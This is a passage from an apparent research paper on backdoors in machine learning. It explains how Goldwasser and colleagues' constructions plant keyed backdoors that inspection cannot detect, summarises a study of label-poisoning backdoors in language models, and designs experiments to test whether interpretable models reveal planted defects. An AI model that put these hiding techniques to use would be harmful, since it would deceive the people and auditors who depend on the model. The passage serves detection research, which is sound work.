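Some backdoors would be undetectable by any analysis that could finish in a reasonable time. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove two results of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it alter the last digits of any application so that the model approves it.

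The broader result covers every classifier, but only when the bank's inspection is limited to submitting applications and seeing the answers. It also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The firm adds a component that treats part of each application as a digital signature and takes over the decision if the signature is valid. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so the bank cannot find even one application on which the altered model differs from the original. But Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide this component, and someone who examined the model itself might see it.

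The stronger result allows the bank to see everything, including the weights and the training data. It covers only two simple kinds of network. The main one has a single hidden layer and classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The lists gᵢ contain random numbers that stay fixed during training, which sets only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest firm chooses the gᵢ so that, for its secret key k, every product gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle in each term by about an odd multiple of π (7π in this example), which reverses the sign of the cosine. The whole sum therefore changes sign, and the model gives the opposite answer. To distinguish these lists from honestly drawn ones, the bank would have to solve certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve and use as the basis for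 new encryption methods.

The other network has a single hidden layer of random ReLU units. Its proof relies on a different assumption, that it is hard to find a small hidden pattern in random data (sparse principal component analysis).

Goldwasser and colleagues call the stronger result a proof of concept. Developers normally keep adjusting a network's first layer during training, and it is an open question whether these backdoors would survive that. The encoders of concept bottleneck models and prototype networks are trained this way, so the proof does not cover them or the ordinary deep networks that someone might use in place of these models.

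In the October 2026 preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko rules out comparable protection for a large class of attacks, backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training can install the trigger rule from those examples, a defender can recover the rule by running the same training again on equally many labelled examples. An attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded with a simple secret rule, and both stayed at chance with a rule designed to be hard to learn.

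This argument assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs. The difficulty with PIP-Net is that an auditor with only clean images has no such examples. Kaneko's theorem is about recovering the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

### What a fair comparison would require

Koh and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model and an ordinary network on images with the same misleading backgrounds, but compared only their errors. Wong and colleagues came closer to comparing how well inspection reveals a defect in each kind of model. They inspected a sparse and an ordinary head on the same toxicity model and found the flaw through the sparse one, but did not measure how often independent readers of each head would have found it.

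A proper test would plant the same defect in both kinds of model, with the same data and encoder architecture, and confirm that both depend on it equally. In Koh and colleagues' experiment, the concept model made fewer errors than the ordinary network, so it may have relied less on the background. If readers then missed the cue more often in the concept model, that could be because the model relied on it less. Researchers could match the two models' reliance on the cue by using Adebayo and colleagues' check, which adds the cue to other images and counts how many predictions switch.

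Each defective model also needs a clean counterpart, and several of each with different random starting points. Otherwise readers could do well by declaring every model defective. A simple score avoids this:

detection score = share of defective models flagged − share of clean models flagged

A reader who flags 40 of 50 defective models and 30 of 50 clean ones scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and one who flags everything scores 0.

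The readers should not know what the defect is or whether there is one. Each should see only one model, because a cue found in the first would be easy to spot in the next. One group should get the transparent model with its built-in explanation, a second the ordinary network with post hoc analysis, and a third the transparent model with the same post hoc analysis. Heat maps, masks and altered images work on transparent models too, so without the third group the test could not separate the benefit of the design from the benefit of the tools. Groups that see only predictions would show what people can find without any explanation.

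For a backdoor, the attacker should have the same access and computing budget with both kinds of model, and should train the model to hide the backdoor from whichever explanation the readers will see. The researchers would have to compare detection rates at equal attack success and equal clean accuracy, since an attacker can usually hide a backdoor better by accepting a less reliable trigger. They would also have to show triggered images to every group of readers or to none.

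Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model's inner workings should be falsifiable, hold up when repeated and predict behaviour not yet observed. Researchers could apply this standard by asking readers to name the suspected cue and then predict which of a set of new images, some with the cue added or removed, the model will get wrong. A reader who merely distrusts the model could lower a rating from 4 to 3 without being able to make those predictions.
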